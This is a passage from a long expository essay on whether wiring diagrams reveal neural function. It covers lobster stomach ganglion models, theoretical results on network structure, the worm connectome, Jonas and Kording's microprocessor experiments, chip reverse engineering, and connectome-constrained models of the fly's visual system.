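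All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the 452,516 normal circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100. Some normal circuits therefore lacked a connection that others had. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the normal circuits. It is also weak in real animals.

A stricter definition of "normal" made little difference. Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Most of the synapses still varied over the full range, so an investigator who had only the rhythm could not infer the parameters. Similarly, researchers have found several algorithms that fit a single small artificial network.

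The parameters still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed. Prinz and colleagues also compared five circuits that had identical synapses but different neurons. One produced a rhythm of the right form. In the other four, LP fired steadily while the other neurons were silent, the bursts were irregular, PY missed every other cycle, or PY fired before LP. The right strength for a synapse therefore depends on the rest of the circuit.

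These numbers describe the models, not lobsters. The 2.2% depends on which strengths Prinz and colleagues chose to try, and it counts every combination equally, though an animal's development may favour some. The model also leaves out two types of neuron. *Models wagging the dog*, a critical reply by Nowotny, Szucs, Selverston and colleagues, uses their own experiments and models to re-examine whether real circuits are built with such different parameters. Prinz and colleagues cite some direct evidence that they are. A membrane current measured in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals, though that is much less than the range in the models.

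A later paper, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, examined which parameters matter most, starting from 100 versions of a modified Prinz model that had different parameters but similar output. If the finding in its title holds in animals, a connectome with accurate synaptic strengths would still omit the properties to which the rhythm is most sensitive, the conductances of the neurons' own membranes.

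### One diagram, several rhythms

Conversely, a single ganglion can produce different rhythms without gaining or losing a connection. Neurons elsewhere in the nervous system release chemical modulators into it, and other modulators arrive in the blood. Modulators change how neurons and synapses behave, often without directly making a cell fire. *Dopamine*, a review of how this modulator affects movement, reports that dopamine alters the membrane currents of pyloric neurons, the strength of their synapses and the place on the axon where impulses start. Modulators can also bias individual neurons towards one of the two rhythms, so a cell's place in the diagram does not fix its role.

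Researchers who turned to simple nervous systems in the mid-twentieth century had hoped that combining anatomy with electrical recordings would give a "functional wiring diagram" that explained behaviour, according to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*. The diagram proved incomplete because it left out modulators, and researchers have to work out each one's effects separately.

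Marder describes a model of five neurons, loosely based on the crab's ganglion. The same set of connections can produce a wide variety of behaviour, depending on the strengths of the synapses. Three quite different mechanisms in the model can also cause almost identical changes in its output. Marder concludes that a connectome is a starting point for hypotheses about how a circuit works.

*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that a combination of modulators, at intermediate concentrations, reduced the differences between individual animals' pyloric rhythms. Prinz and colleagues, who tested their models only under normal conditions, had earlier suggested that fewer would pass if they also had to respond properly to modulators. When several sets of parameters seem to fit any other network, an investigator could likewise test the network under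 conditions where the candidates should differ.

### Which connections a set of responses requires

Prinz and colleagues found by brute force that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak. In *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020) derived such requirements mathematically for a simpler kind of network. They use "function" to mean a set of measured responses, not a task, and they asked which connections must exist in every network that gives those responses.

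Their simplest example has two input units connected to one output unit with strengths w₁ and w₂. The output unit has a threshold, so its response is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the inputs. Suppose an investigator knows two facts: the unit responds with 1 when both inputs are 1, and it is silent when input 1 is 1 and input 2 is −1. The response of 1 requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 exactly. The silence requires only that w₁ − w₂ is zero or less, because the threshold turns every negative total into the same zero. Many pairs of strengths meet both conditions.

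| w₁ | w₂ | Total when inputs are 1 and 1 | Total when inputs are 1 and −1 | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 and 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 and 0 |

The connection from input 2 is excitatory in every solution, because w₂ is always at least 0.5. Biswas and Fitzgerald call this connection a "certain" synapse. The connection from input 1 can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. If the unit had no threshold, only the top row would fit.

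The reasoning extends to large networks, including those with feedback. When activity is steady, each unit's response depends only on its own incoming connections, so one can analyse each unit separately. Each pattern in which a unit responds fixes one combination of its incoming strengths, while each pattern in which it is silent only limits a combination to zero or below. Combinations that no pattern constrains can take any value.

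For patterns that are mutually orthogonal and scaled to unit length, Biswas and Fitzgerald proved that a connection must exist, with a known sign, if and only if

y > W √[(s² + u²) / (c² + s² + u²)].

Here y is the overall size of the receiving unit's responses, and W is the largest plausible overall size of its incoming connection strengths. The correlation between the sending and receiving units' activity is c, which has the same sign as the connection. The terms s and u measure doubt: s covers patterns in which the receiver stayed silent when, based on the correlation, the sender's activity should have driven it, and u is the part of the sender's possible activity that the investigator never tested.

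In the example, scaling the patterns makes y about 0.71, and c² is 0.5 for both inputs. Input 2 has s = 0 and u = 0, so the right-hand side is zero and the connection is certain. Input 1 was active when the unit stayed silent, so s² = 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.71W. Its connection is certain only if W is less than 1. This agrees with the table, where the strengths 0 and 1 have an overall size of exactly 1.

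Anatomists can check the result, because it is easier to see whether a synapse exists than to measure its strength. But the result assumes that the investigator has recorded all the relevant neurons and that their activity is steady, so it does not apply directly to a rhythm. It also excludes modulators. If an anatomist looked for a synapse that the result predicts and did not find it, the model of the neurons would most likely be wrong.

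### What wiring rules out when the neurons are unknown

Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2018), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, supposed that an investigator has a circuit's wiring diagram but doesn't know what the circuit does or the detailed properties of its neurons. They asked which computations the diagram rules out, whatever those properties are. A computation here is any rule that turns the timing of incoming impulses into the timing of outgoing ones. They considered only feedforward networks, which have no loops, and assumed a few basic facts about neurons, such as that past impulses affect a neuron for only a limited time.

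A single neuron with limited memory cannot perform some tasks. Suppose input 1 delivers impulses at regular intervals, and input 2 delivers only two impulses, each at the same time as one from input 1. The neuron must fire after input 2's second impulse but not after its first. It cannot do this if the gap between those two impulses is longer than its memory, because its recent past is the same both times.

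Two neurons, A and B, can store a record of an impulse. Neuron A fires on every other beat, and an impulse from input 2 makes it fire a beat early, which switches it from odd beats to even ones. Neuron B fires only when it receives both inputs and a signal from A at the same moment. A's signal coincides with input 2's second impulse but not its first, so B can fire only on the second. A's switch to even beats is the record of the first impulse, and it lasts as long as the beat continues.

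Adding neurons does not always enable a network to do a task. Ramaswamy and Banerjee considered networks with three or more inputs in which no neuron before the output receives signals, directly or indirectly, from all of them. Suppose the inputs take long turns being active, and the network must fire after two rounds but not after one. Each neuron before the output is unconnected to at least one input. During that input's turn, the neuron receives nothing and the effects of earlier signals disappear, so it ends both rounds in the same state. The output neuron therefore cannot respond differently to the two rounds. No network of this kind can do the task, whatever its size, but two neurons that both receive every input can.

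Their other main result limits how far this approach can go. They proved that for every feedforward network, of any size and depth, there is one just two layers deep that does exactly the same thing. The proof has two steps:

- Every feedforward network of these neurons has three properties. Its output depends only on past input, delaying the input delays the output equally, and a long enough silence erases the effect of earlier input.
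- Two layers can perform any computation with these properties. An intermediate neuron fires pairs of impulses, and the gap within each pair encodes, in its decimal digits, the times of all the input impulses since the last long silence. The output neuron reads this gap, along with the most recent input, and fires when it should.

Knowing only that a circuit has two layers therefore doesn't rule out anything that a deeper feedforward circuit could do. The specific connections within the two layers may still rule something out, as they do in the networks with separated inputs.

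No real neuron could time its impulses precisely enough to store a long history in the gap between two of them. Ramaswamy and Banerjee suggest adding realistic assumptions, such as noise or the rule that a neuron either excites all its partners or inhibits them all, and then seeing what the wiring rules out. The proof is best read as showing how much depends on facts about the units. Its assumptions also exclude feedback loops, electrical synapses and neurons that fire on the rebound from inhibition. The stomach ganglion has all three, so the proof does not cover it.

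### The worm's connectome

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, about ten times as many as the stomach ganglion has, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. For a long time nobody could check on a large scale whether signals travel through the worm's nervous system as one would predict from the map.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and two colleagues reported such a test. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while imaging the activity of the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because some neurons release neuropeptides, which can act on cells with no direct connection to the sender. Some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms with a defect in neuropeptide release. Some of these effects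 took less than a second, so neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as slowly influence the wired circuit. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

Models of the worm's movement have the same problem as models of the lobster's stomach. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, from 2018, examined whether a repeating unit of the worm's nerve cord could generate the rhythm for crawling. Many sets of parameters worked, but they relied on different connections. A synapse from one type of motor neuron (VD) to another (VA) helped fine-tune the pattern in 46% of these solutions. A gap junction that the best solution used for fine-tuning was unnecessary in 96% of the solutions. The modelled unit was a statistical summary of the anatomy, so the modellers checked the reconstructed wiring and found the essential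 connections of one version together in three places.

More recent models are far more ambitious. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues linked a detailed simulation of the worm's neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive target as real worms do. They built the model from recordings of neural activity as well as the connectome, and they knew in advance what behaviour to look for. The researchers who built connectome models of the fly's visual system also knew what to look for.

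## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers still lack many facts about the units in the worm and the stomach ganglion, but in a computer chip they can know every connection, how every unit behaves and what each is doing at any moment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a chip to test the popular belief that a shortage of data is the main thing holding neuroscience back.

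Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the packaging with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow and had no working controls, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

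The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had a similar idea in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range and noting which damaged component went with which fault. In his view, they would understand the radio when they could repair a broken one. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, and she ends up knowing which parts are necessary but not how a computer works. Jonas and Kording thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a brain, and they actually ran their experiments.

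### What an engineer knows about the chip

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect the one-byte registers that hold them to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds them. A later instruction may copy the result to memory.

Each part has smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-bit numbers, built from one-bit adders. These contain logic gates, such as AND, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and each gate consists of a few transistors. An engineer can explain what a register does without mentioning any particular transistor. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would produce this kind of description. Because they already had the description, they could judge how close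 each method came, which nobody can do for a brain.

Jonas and Kording wrote that engineers understand a microprocessor like the 6502 at every level. The Visual6502 team is more cautious about the 6502 itself, saying that many people know its instructions but almost nobody apart from the designers knows how the physical chip carries them out.

### Seven analyses

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring, using a clustering method from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). The method assumes that units of one type have the same probability of connecting to units of another type at a given distance. On a connectome of the mouse retina, the resulting types closely matched those that anatomists recognise. On the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, they found a type that stores bits in time with the clock,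 two types that mostly act as inverters (which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) and a type that controls how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These distinctions are real, but Jonas and Kording could label them only because they knew the circuit. The transistors are all physically alike, so a researcher would be wrong to take the clusters for different kinds of cell.

They then ablated the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

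| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) explains that the apparent "Donkey Kong transistors" among the 186 carry out general operations that one program uses and another does not. Jonas and Kording doubted that the pattern would hold for other games. The 1,565 transistors whose removal apparently did no harm are no easier to interpret, since the chip may need them for something that none of the three games does before its first frame.

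To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and compared the impulse rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some of them to a single preferred brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five examples they presented was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the transistors' activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

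Analyzing many transistors together was not much more informative. In a sample of 64, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but shuffling the recordings greatly changed how many transistors were active at the same moment, which showed that they did not act independently. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlations in nerve cells, and often hope that it will reveal how the cells interact. In the chip, it came from very simple interactions between switches, so the pattern does not point to any particular mechanism.

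Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, much as electrodes and scanners do with brain tissue. The averages looked like recordings from a brain, with different rhythms in different regions and a similar spread of power across frequencies. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows, although neuroscientists look to such rhythms for clues to computation and to communication between regions.

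Jonas and Kording next applied Granger causality to these averages. One signal Granger-causes another if the pasts of both signals together predict the second better than its own past does alone. The analysis correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall. Even the correct results were easier to get because they had placed each "electrode" over a circuit whose function they knew.

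Dimensionality reduction came closest to recovering the chip's real organisation. It approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few time courses. Jonas and Kording used six, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip's operation, but identifying them leaves most of how it executes an instruction unexplained. Without the list of known signals, an investigator would not have known what the six time courses represented.

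More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) derived an upper limit on the number of dimensions in neural recordings averaged over repetitions of a task. This limit depends on how varied the task is and how smoothly the activity changes with it, not on how many neurons are recorded. Jonas and Kording similarly blamed the narrow range of their games, which used only some of the chip's capabilities while starting up.

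### Looking for an adder

Jonas and Kording suggested three remedies. One was to isolate a single operation, for example by making the processor repeat the same piece of arithmetic while they ablated its transistors. Another was to develop analyses that search for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. The third was better theories, which they wrote "could most obviously have helped", because if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

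A one-bit adder shows what that search would involve. It does the work of one column in a written sum. Let a and b be the two binary digits in the column, and let c be the digit carried from the column to the right. The adder has to produce a sum digit s to write down and a digit d to carry to the left, such that

a + b + c = 2d + s.

| How many of a, b and c are 1 | Carry d | Sum digit s |
|---|---|---|
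| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who expected binary addition would look for three wires that all affect the same two outputs, set those wires to each of the eight combinations of 0 and 1, and check the results against the table. They would also expect to find eight such circuits in a row, with the carry from each feeding the next. The lowest digit of a number could then affect every digit of the sum, as when adding 1 to 01111111 gives 10000000, while the highest digit could affect only the highest digit of the sum and the final carry. Ablation would also become informative, because disabling a transistor that belongs to the carry should spoil 1 + 1 but not 1 + 0.

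The same circuit is hard to understand without the idea of addition. When c is 0, the carry d behaves like an AND gate for a and b, and when c is 1, it behaves like an OR gate, which gives 1 if either input is 1. Tuning curves would be misleading. If all eight combinations of inputs occur equally often, d is 1 in three quarters of the cases where a is 1 and in one quarter of those where a is 0, so it seems to respond to a. But s is 1 in half the cases whatever the value of a, and the same is true for b and c. An investigator who tested one input at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the wire carrying the sum is unrelated to the numbers being added.

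Jonas and Kording did not carry out this search, but they thought it might succeed if the investigators understood binary encoding well and could control the inputs and outputs of a small part of the chip. Their study is therefore direct evidence that the unguided analyses failed, but not that a guided one would have worked. They were also unsure how well the approach would work in neuroscience. They thought people might be able to guess a model and correct it by testing if the brain is simple, but warned that the process might never converge if it is not.

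In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes finding the adder from the bottom up. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then on a handful of transistors to discover the gates, and then on a small circuit such as an adder. Jonas and Kording did not try this kind of stimulation, although neuroscientists had begun to use it on small groups of cells in zebrafish.

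For a one-bit adder, this would work without any hypothesis about arithmetic, because eight trials fill in the whole table. The experimenter would still have to choose the right wires as inputs and outputs. The tables also grow quickly. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, which gives 131,072 combinations. Someone has to think of addition to make sense of a table that large. Working up from one-bit adders avoids the large table, but only because the chip consists of modules that keep their functions when combined. Benster points out that we do not know whether the brain can be summarised in this way.

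### Whether a chip is a fair test

Sejnowski, who had trained the network on curved surfaces, called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He argued that brains are variable and highly redundant, and that their connections change with learning. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. In the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", while a processor can run any number of programs.

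Jonas and Kording agreed that a brain is not a processor, but argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is deterministic, has one kind of transistor and far fewer modules, and researchers can run any experiment they like on it. They saw little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

This answers the points about variability and redundancy better than the one about software. Donkey Kong is a list of instructions in memory, and the 6502's function is to execute whatever instructions it receives, so nobody should expect one of its transistors to correspond to anything on the screen. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops this objection. Engineers design the levels of a computer separately, so that programmers can ignore the transistors. Development and learning gradually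 adjust a brain as a whole, as training does an artificial network. This may be why their units track things in the outside world more closely than transistors do. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular person and have erased specific memories in animals, and researchers can steer language models by changing the activity of selected units.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that tuning and ablation are as uninformative in brains as they were in the chip. But the chip results still show that both methods can give clear, repeatable answers that are misleading, and that researchers may not be able to detect the mistake from the data. They also show that researchers can be misled by choosing the wrong behaviour to explain. A researcher who had chosen "executing instructions" as the behaviour would have compared instructions instead of games.

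Another criticism is that the analyses were deliberately crude. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him that he was attacking a straw man. He and Kording had set out to check the "naïve use" of standard methods, and they acknowledged that newer ones might reveal more. They also ran each analysis separately, without using the results to design another experiment. A researcher who had found the clock signal might then have slowed the clock or looked at what changed on each tick. The study therefore tests inferring function directly from data, and provides little evidence about repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them on the parts. Jonas drew a fairly modest lesson, warning against collecting large datasets without theories that can guide the experiments and that the results could refute.

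### How engineers recover a chip's organisation

Engineers reverse-engineer chips from their physical layout, which seems to contradict the argument. For example, Balazs Beregnyei derived a circuit diagram of a 6502 from his own photograph of the silicon, according to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents*. A research field is devoted to this problem, partly because companies and governments want to check for counterfeit chips and hidden malicious circuits. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 of its papers.

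The work usually starts from a list of gates and their connections. Engineers divide the gates into groups, for instance by looking for dense connections, as Vishwanathan and colleagues did with the zebrafish's neurons. They find registers by looking for storage elements with the same control signals, or with the same sources and destinations for their data. They then compare each group with a library of known circuits, or search for telltale features. Chains of carries suggest arithmetic, and certain patterns of exclusive-or gates suggest adders. Engineers tell a number's low digits from its high ones by counting how many output digits each input can affect. Once they suspect that a circuit adds, they can use software to prove that it does so correctly for every possible input.

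These successes show that wiring and the properties of units can sometimes reveal function. They do not show that this can be done without a hypothesis, because engineers rely at almost every step on knowing how people design digital circuits. Even the 6502's wiring diagram depended on such knowledge. The microscope images did not capture one layer of the chip, so the Visual6502 team inferred another 1,018 transistors from the arrangement of the rest. According to Visual6502, most of the signal names in the team's simulator came from an existing block diagram by Donald Hanson.

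Still, the engineers can find an adder in an unfamiliar chip without knowing whether the chip runs games or controls a lift. At least in the early stages, a catalogue of likely parts can therefore partly replace the guess about overall function that the argument says an investigator needs. Neuroscientists have a much shorter catalogue. It includes coincidence detectors and integrators, but researchers came to look for both by first asking what an animal had to compute.

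Several groups have tried to automate the engineers' work. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) groups one-bit storage elements into registers using both their connections and their positions on the chip. On nine designs, including processors, its groupings scored an average of 0.95 for agreement with the designers' own, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method that used only connections scored 0.86. Positions help because designers place related elements close together to shorten the wires, but registers often overlap, so positions alone led to mistakes. Even a correct grouping does not show what each register is for.

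Assigning functions to modules is harder. Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to find the boundaries between modules and classify each module by what it does, but such a classifier can only assign functions that appear in its training examples. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that searches for chains of carries. The tool identified the arithmetic unit of a simple eight-bit microprocessor, which is close to what Jonas and Kording had hoped for. But across all the designs, only 29% of the modules it built around such chains matched an operation it could recognize. The designs also contained dedicated carry components, which are much easier to spot than an adder among bare transistors.

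Analyzing a commercial chip still takes a lot of manual work. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes a case study of a chip from an iPhone. The researchers found candidate adders and counters by scanning for connected carry gates, but had to identify by hand 615 gates belonging to five of the chip's interfaces. A common way to find control circuitry is to look for gates connected in loops. That would not have narrowed the search much on this chip, because more than 5,000 gates belonged to a single interconnected loop.

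Karadağ and colleagues concluded that nobody had automated the whole process. For the last step, working out what a recovered algorithm is for, researchers had proposed only manual analysis by experts. Progress is also hard to judge, because the reviewers could reproduce the key results with only seven of the 30 published tools and datasets.

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the experiments with a team of AI agents that plan them, write test programs for a processor, and revise both after seeing the results. The agents look for hidden properties of the processor's design that may be related to security weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues evaluated them on two real processors and a simulated one. The agents choose which instructions the processor executes, a control that Jonas and Kording lacked when they used video games, but the agents don't have the processor's wiring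 diagram.

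## The fly's visual system: predicting function from wiring

Engineers can find an adder in an unfamiliar chip because people build chips from standard parts. Nobody designed the fruit fly's brain, but three studies published in 2024 used its wiring to predict what particular neurons do, and most of the predictions that could be checked were correct. This is the strongest evidence that structure can reveal function. All three studies also relied on some knowledge of function, which differed from study to study.

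### What the fly's connectome contains

The FlyWire project mapped the brain of an adult female fly from electron microscope images. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) puts the map's size at more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The map records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Software can also predict from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, which usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits its partners. Before the full map existed, modellers used about 15% of the fly's neurons and estimated connections from the cells' shapes and positions. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, those models had limited power to predict specific neurons' activity.

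Each optic lobe, which processes signals from one eye, contains about 40,000 neurons. Anatomists have sorted them all into types, more than 200 of which lie entirely within the lobe. Seung notes in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) that physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of these types. The lobe's repetitive structure makes its wiring easier to interpret. The eye has 700 to 900 facets, each matched by a column of neurons, and many types have one cell in every column. A neuron's inputs therefore indicate which part of the view it responds to.

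Like other wiring diagrams, this one leaves out the neurons' parameters and the effects of modulators. It also omits electrical synapses. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers would need molecular measurements as well as the wiring to infer the missing parameters.

### Training a network with the fly's connections

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the optic lobe that detects motion. Physiologists had already identified T4 and T5 cells as the first in this pathway to respond more to movement in one direction than in others. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Both come in four subtypes, one each for up, down, left and right.

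The model combined partial reconstructions that predate the full map, and repeated the same wiring in every column. It had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V_i of neuron i followed

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α σ N f(V_j) + V_rest + e_i,

where N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σ is their sign (+1 or −1) and α is the strength of one synapse. The function f is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The term e_i is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive.

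Lappalainen and colleagues took N from the connectome and σ mostly from data on which genes each cell type expresses. They did not know the time constants τ, the resting voltages V_rest or the synapse strengths α. To reduce the number of unknowns, they assumed that all cells of a type share the same τ and V_rest, and that α depends only on the types of the two cells. Ten synapses from one type to another are then twice as strong as five between the same two types, but could be weaker than five between a different pair. This left 734 free parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one type counts twice) and 604 synapse strengths. A network of the same size with no information about its wiring would have more than two billion.

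They set these parameters by training the network to estimate how each part of an image is moving, using clips from a computer-animated film. A small second network converted the neurons' activity at each moment into the estimate. It had no access to earlier activity, so it could not detect motion by itself. Training used no recordings from real neurons.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and compared them with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model that performed the task best was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are selective for the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them are not. One clear mistake was that the modeled Tm4 cells, which feed into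 T5, responded to a brief flash with the wrong sign.

To find out where this accuracy came from, they removed parts of the information.

| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring and signs, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections between cells and signs but no synapse counts, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
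| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Wiring and signs were thus enough to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, with no assumption about the task. This is probably because each inhibitory step along a pathway reverses the signal and each excitatory step preserves it, whatever the exact strengths. Detecting direction also depends on timing. In the model, a T4 cell receives fast excitation at the centre of its receptive field and delayed inhibition from one side, and the two coincide only when movement is in one direction. The connectome doesn't contain the time constants behind this delay, so they had to come from the assumed task.

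The models that performed the task better also had more realistic T4 and T5 cells, with a correlation of 0.60. This is some evidence that the assumed task was roughly right. It also means that investigators without recordings could still rank rival models by task performance.

### When the same wiring allows different activity

The 50 models had the same wiring and performed the task about equally well, but their predictions for some neurons differed. In one group of models, the T4 subtype that responds most to upward movement in real flies also responded most to upward movement. In another group it responded most to downward movement, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only 0.4% higher in the models with the direction reversed than in those with the correct direction.

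Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 prefers light and Mi9 prefers dark. The models that swapped these preferences also reversed T4's preferred direction. Someone who recorded only from T4 could therefore discard the wrong models and correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem more generally, in networks where an investigator knows the connections but not the parameters of the units. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* reports that, in their theory, recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which pattern of activity is correct when the wiring allows several.

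Recording one unit can reveal the activity of another. Suppose that units A and B each receive an input of 1, multiply it by an unknown gain, and pass the result to an output unit through connections of strength 1. If the task requires an output of 3, the activities of A and B could be any pair that adds up to 3, such as 1 and 2. If a recording shows that A's activity is 1, B's must be 2. If a third unit, C, reached the output through a connection of strength 0.001, its gain would hardly affect the output, and an investigator could predict the output well without knowing C's gain.

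*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes that in larger networks, too, some settings of single neurons strongly affect the activity while others barely change it. A few recordings can be enough if they determine the combinations of settings that strongly affect it.

Sparse wiring reduces the ambiguity too. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reproduce each one using only its task, which units were connected, and the sign of each connection. The median correlation between the activity of matching units was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. Fewer connections leave fewer unknown strengths, and probably fewer ways of doing the task. When they also supplied noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.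 Synapse counts give relative strengths between cells of the same two types, so the fly model lies somewhere between the cases with and without strength estimates.

In this test, the copies learned exactly the same task as the originals. Nobody knows the optic lobe's task that precisely, and detecting motion is only one of its functions. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* points out that if researchers change the assumed task, they may have to fit the parameters again.

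### Reading a cell's preferred angle from its inputs

Seung attempted a harder test, predicting the responses of cells that nobody had recorded. He began with three types of Dm3 cell, each with dendrites pointing in a different direction. Their strongest input comes from Tm1, a type with one cell per column. Earlier recordings had shown that Tm1 cells respond to darkening in an area about one facet wide. Seung could therefore estimate a Dm3 cell's receptive field by mapping its Tm1 inputs onto a hexagonal grid representing the eye.

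The estimated fields were short, narrow strips. A typical Dm3 cell received strong input from three columns in a row, although its dendrites reached across many more. Seung fitted an ellipse to the inputs of each of 1,273 cells, and the ellipses were usually about four times as long as wide. Each Dm3 type lined up with one of the three main axes of the grid, so he predicted that it responds best to dark lines or edges at that angle. The same method gave preferred angles for three TmY types, each roughly perpendicular to one of the Dm3 angles.

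Dm3 cells mostly inhibit cells with a different preferred angle, and TmY cells mostly excite others of their own type. Theorists had proposed both arrangements for the mammalian visual cortex more than 40 years earlier, as ways to sharpen tuning to an angle or to recognise it at slightly different positions. Seung compared the fly's wiring with these proposals and concluded that the six types belong to a circuit for form vision, the recognition of shapes.

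Seung's prediction about preferred angles is more secure than his conclusion about form vision. The units in Sejnowski and Lehky's network also preferred particular angles, but their role was to compute curvature. Seung did look beyond receptive fields, tracing where the TmY cells send their signals. One target, LC15, receives input from all three TmY types, so he reasoned that it should respond to a line at any angle, and earlier recordings had shown that it does. Another, LC10e, receives its TmY input mainly from two of the types. If its threshold is high, it may fire only when both are active, which would make it a detector of corners or T-junctions, but if the threshold is low, either type alone would be enough. As with hidden units A and B in the five-unit network, we can't tell which from the wiring diagram alone.

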